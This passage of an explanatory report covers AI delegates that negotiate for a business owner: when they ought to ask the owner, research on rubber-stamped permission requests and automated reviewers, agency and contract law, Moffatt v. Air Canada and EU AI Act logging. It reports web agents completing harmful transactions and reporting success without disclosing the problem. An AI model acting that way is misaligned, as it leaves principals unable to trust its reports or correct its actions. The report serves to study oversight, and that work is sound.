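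Rules of thumb for designers fit the same formula. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends considering whether an action is reversible, how far it affects other people, how confident the agent is, what the action costs, and whether it is new. Irreversible or expensive actions have a high *L*. *p* is high when the agent is unsure what the user wants or has never taken the action before.

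A delegate may estimate *p* well and still not act on it. *SEAM* (2026, not the virtual-reality system of the same name) studied agents that operate websites. When asked whether anything should stop a transaction, models using extended reasoning answered "stop" in 90 to 97% of harmful tasks. When not asked, they often went ahead and reported success without telling the user about the problem. Asking them first reduced harmful confirmations by only 5 to 12 percentage points.

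Agents also tended to lose track of facts from earlier screens. They answered "stop" in 29 to 45% of harmful tasks when the relevant fact was on the current screen, but in only 2 to 14% when they had read it several screens before. A delegate that read "no minimum orders" 40 minutes ago might have the same problem, so the system should remind it of the relevant limit just before any commitment. For large sums, a fixed rule that makes the delegate ask the principal is safer than relying on the delegate's own judgement.

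Some agents ask fairly often. CFA UK's *Technology and Innovation Community* cites Anthropic's study of its programming agent, Claude Code, which found that on the most complex tasks the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it.

### Approving without reading

The interruption rule assumes that the owner considers the question. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most requests are probably harmless, so the company also ran a test with 1,053 paid testers, in which it changed one request partway through a session to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

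If the owner catches only 13.6% of the minimum orders they would object to, the £100 benefit of asking falls to £13.60, which is less than the £60 the pause costs. A small-business owner with one question about their own money would surely do better than a paid tester working on practice code. But a delegate that takes 20 calls a day and asks three questions on each would pass 50 questions before the end of the first day.

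*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect "habit, fatigue, or a need to keep moving" rather than growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the action went ahead without the user seeing an approval request, usually because they had switched requests off. In 31, the request didn't make the action's effect clear.

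A clearer request helps people decide. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions about requests from an agent. Half the requests broke the user's instructions, and each volunteer saw requests in one of four formats. The last column applies the volunteers' refusal rates to the supply call, where a perfect answer would be worth £100 and the pause costs £60.

| What the person sees | Forbidden requests approved | Median time | Value of asking |
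|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 16 seconds | £45 |
| The exact details as well | 43.3% | 23 seconds | £57 |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 39 seconds | £68 |
| The same facts, with their combined effect spelled out | 24.2% | 33 seconds | £76 |

With these figures, only the last two formats justify the pause. The benefit of more information is clearer than the benefit of arranging it better, because the difference between the last two rows could be chance. People also refused more good requests, 14% with the last format compared with 8% with the short description. The value column doesn't account for these refusals or the longer wait.

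In the supply call, a good question to the owner would therefore state the total: "You set a limit of £10,000. Accepting 500 more cases brings the order to £10,700. Approve, refuse or join the call?" An owner who answered as fast as the volunteers in the last group would need about half a minute, which is a long but feasible pause.

Another option is to have a second model decide. In Anthropic's test, an automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic sells the product it tested. The commands were also dangerous for almost anyone, whereas only the owner knows whether the shop can sell 600 cases. A second model is therefore better suited to enforcing a limit than to replacing the owner's judgement. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of research and commercial agents, found that a model reviewer is often the only alternative to having the user approve each step,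 and that users may have little or no control over it.

People seem to read plans more carefully than single requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its permission requests. Plans may just contain more to object to, but the difference is still a reason to put effort into the mandate while no supplier is waiting for an answer.

### What agency law expects of human agents

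The law of agency determines who bears the consequences when one person bargains for another. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) summarises the American rules, which courts often cite. These rules are easiest to understand if the owner sends a human buyer instead of an AI.

The buyer has actual authority to do what they reasonably believe the owner wants, judging from what the owner has told them. A mandate creates this kind of authority. The buyer has apparent authority when something the owner said or did leads the supplier to reasonably believe that the buyer may act for the owner. Suppose the owner emails the supplier, "My buyer will settle the renewal with you", but privately tells the buyer not to accept a minimum order. If the buyer accepts one anyway, the minimum order can still bind the owner.

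*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that apparent authority puts the risk on the principal, who has to manage what outsiders believe. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that principals who want to escape liability typically argue either that there was no agency or that the agent exceeded its authority. A private limit on the agent's authority does little to support the second argument if the owner gave the supplier a different impression. Stating the limit in the invitation, with a line such as "only I can confirm minimum orders", would help much more.

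The buyer also has to tell the owner all material facts that affect the owner's interests, a duty that LibreTexts' *Duties of Agents and Principals* lists alongside loyalty and obedience. A buyer who heard that two drivers had left and didn't mention it would probably break this duty.

Even before the buyer mentions it to the owner, the law may treat the owner as knowing it. The American Law Institute quotes a federal appeals court's rule that a principal is generally treated as knowing a fact the agent knows if it is material to the agent's duties. If the spring stock arrives late and the owner accuses the supplier of hiding the risk, the supplier can reply that its colleague told the buyer.

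### Ratification and missing facts

Under the American Law Institute's definition, an unauthorised act that the principal ratifies is treated as if the agent had been authorised to do it. Confirming the 30-day terms isn't ratification, because the mandate allowed the delegate to accept them provisionally. Agreement to a minimum order that the mandate ruled out would need ratification.

To ratify an act, a principal must know the relevant facts. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model instruction for juries in federal courts in the western United States, requires a conscious decision by someone with "full and complete knowledge of all relevant events". Justia's *CACI No. 3710. Ratification*, a similar instruction from California, quotes a court's holding that a principal must know all the material facts, particularly what the supposed agent did.

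Suppose the buyer accepts the minimum order of 600 cases in return for last year's price. The buyer reports only "Secured last year's price", and the owner replies, "Great, go ahead." The owner hasn't knowingly approved the minimum order, so the reply probably doesn't ratify it. The supplier now expects to sell 600 cases, while the owner expects a low price without conditions. A report that included the minimum order would have let the owner accept or refuse the actual deal.

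Under the California instruction, a principal also can't accept only part of a transaction, so an owner who wants last year's price must take the 600 cases too. An owner who received the full transcript but never opened it may have trouble persuading a court that they didn't know what was in it.

For ratification, the owner needs to have the knowledge personally. If the buyer's knowledge counted, the requirement would always be met, because agents know what they did. After the same report, the owner may therefore count as knowing about the missing drivers, which weakens a complaint about late delivery, but not know enough about the minimum order to approve it effectively.

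### When the agent is software

These rules don't apply directly to an AI delegate. Kleinberger's agency textbook (2011) states that a machine or computer program "cannot be an agent". *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes this as the apparent consensus, but also cites scholars who disagree, including some who would treat AI systems as "constructive agents". Software can't owe the owner a duty to pass on facts, so an owner who gets a bad report has to complain to the vendor, under the vendor's terms. It is also unclear whether an owner can ratify, in the strict sense, what software did, because ratification requires an agent or someone claiming to be one.

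Contract law instead tends to treat the AI's acts as those of the person using it. The main American statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted, according to the law firm Proskauer. *Section 14* of the Massachusetts version (Massachusetts General Court) allows an "electronic agent" to form a contract with a person. Two electronic agents can also form one, even if no human knew about or reviewed the terms. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that AI agents can probably make binding transactions for people under the act.

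"Nobody at the shop read it" is therefore a poor defence. However, the act applies only when both sides have agreed to deal electronically, and it fits an online order better than a spoken promise on a call.

UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), from the United Nations body for international trade law, addresses unexpected outcomes more explicitly. Under Article 7, an automated system's action counts as the action of whoever uses the system, and the outcome being unexpected doesn't alone change that. The Model Law has no force until a country enacts it.

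Countries can also adopt an optional article that protects users from some mistakes. The other side can't rely on an action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. If the delegate accepts £140 a case instead of £14, the supplier should notice the mistake. If it accepts £15, the supplier has no reason to suspect one, so the owner would probably have to pay.

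Article 7 also gives priority to any procedure the two sides have agreed for deciding whom an action is attributed to. Before the first call, the owner and the supplier could sign a short agreement that nothing the delegate says is final until the owner confirms it in writing. This would protect the owner better than a limit that only the delegate knows about. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft set of standard terms for businesses that use automated systems to make contracts, but the European Law Institute hasn't approved it yet.

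### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A principal can also be liable for what an AI says even when no contract results. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims.

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt that passengers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page with the correct policy, which didn't allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets, flew, and then applied for the reduced fare, but the airline refused.

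Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

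Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, meaning the airline carelessly gave false information and the customer lost money by reasonably relying on it. The delegate's guess that the shop had sold "about 400" cases could lead to a similar claim if the supplier based a price on it. The supplier's case would be harder, because the tribunal relied partly on the relationship between a company and a consumer. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, and a supplier who records the call may likewise have better evidence than an owner who kept only a summary.

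The decision doesn't bind other courts, but PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes it as the point when companies' legal exposure became clear. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports a later American ruling. On 24 July 2026, a court let the conservative activist Robby Starbuck continue his defamation suit against Google over false statements by its AI. The ruling doesn't decide whether Google is liable.

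### Logging and oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act could require some companies to keep logs of a delegate's work and have a person oversee it, though its main duties of this kind cover only "high-risk" uses. These include choosing between job applicants but not ordinary supply calls. An AI interviewer like the one in the Philippine hiring experiment could therefore fall under these rules if a company used it in the EU.

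The EU has postponed these duties. The law firm Cooley reports that the amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment. According to ComplexDiscovery, they start on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI inside regulated products, and the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 didn't change.

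| Duty | Which delegates it could cover | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| The system automatically logs events (Article 12) | High-risk, such as a job interviewer | 2 December 2027 |
| A person can oversee the system and stop it (Article 14) | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| The company using it assigns competent overseers and keeps the logs for at least six months (Article 26) | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
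| People learn that they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious (Article 50) | Any that talks to people | 2 August 2026 |

Only the last of these would normally matter for the supply call. The supplier would learn from it that the voice belongs to an AI, but not what the AI may agree to, so the owner would still have to explain the limits.

Even for high-risk uses, six months of logs may not be enough for a principal. If a delegate agreed in August to a delivery in March, the company could delete the log before the goods were due. Article 12 also requires a log of events rather than a transcript, so a company might comply without recording a condition such as "if the owner confirms".
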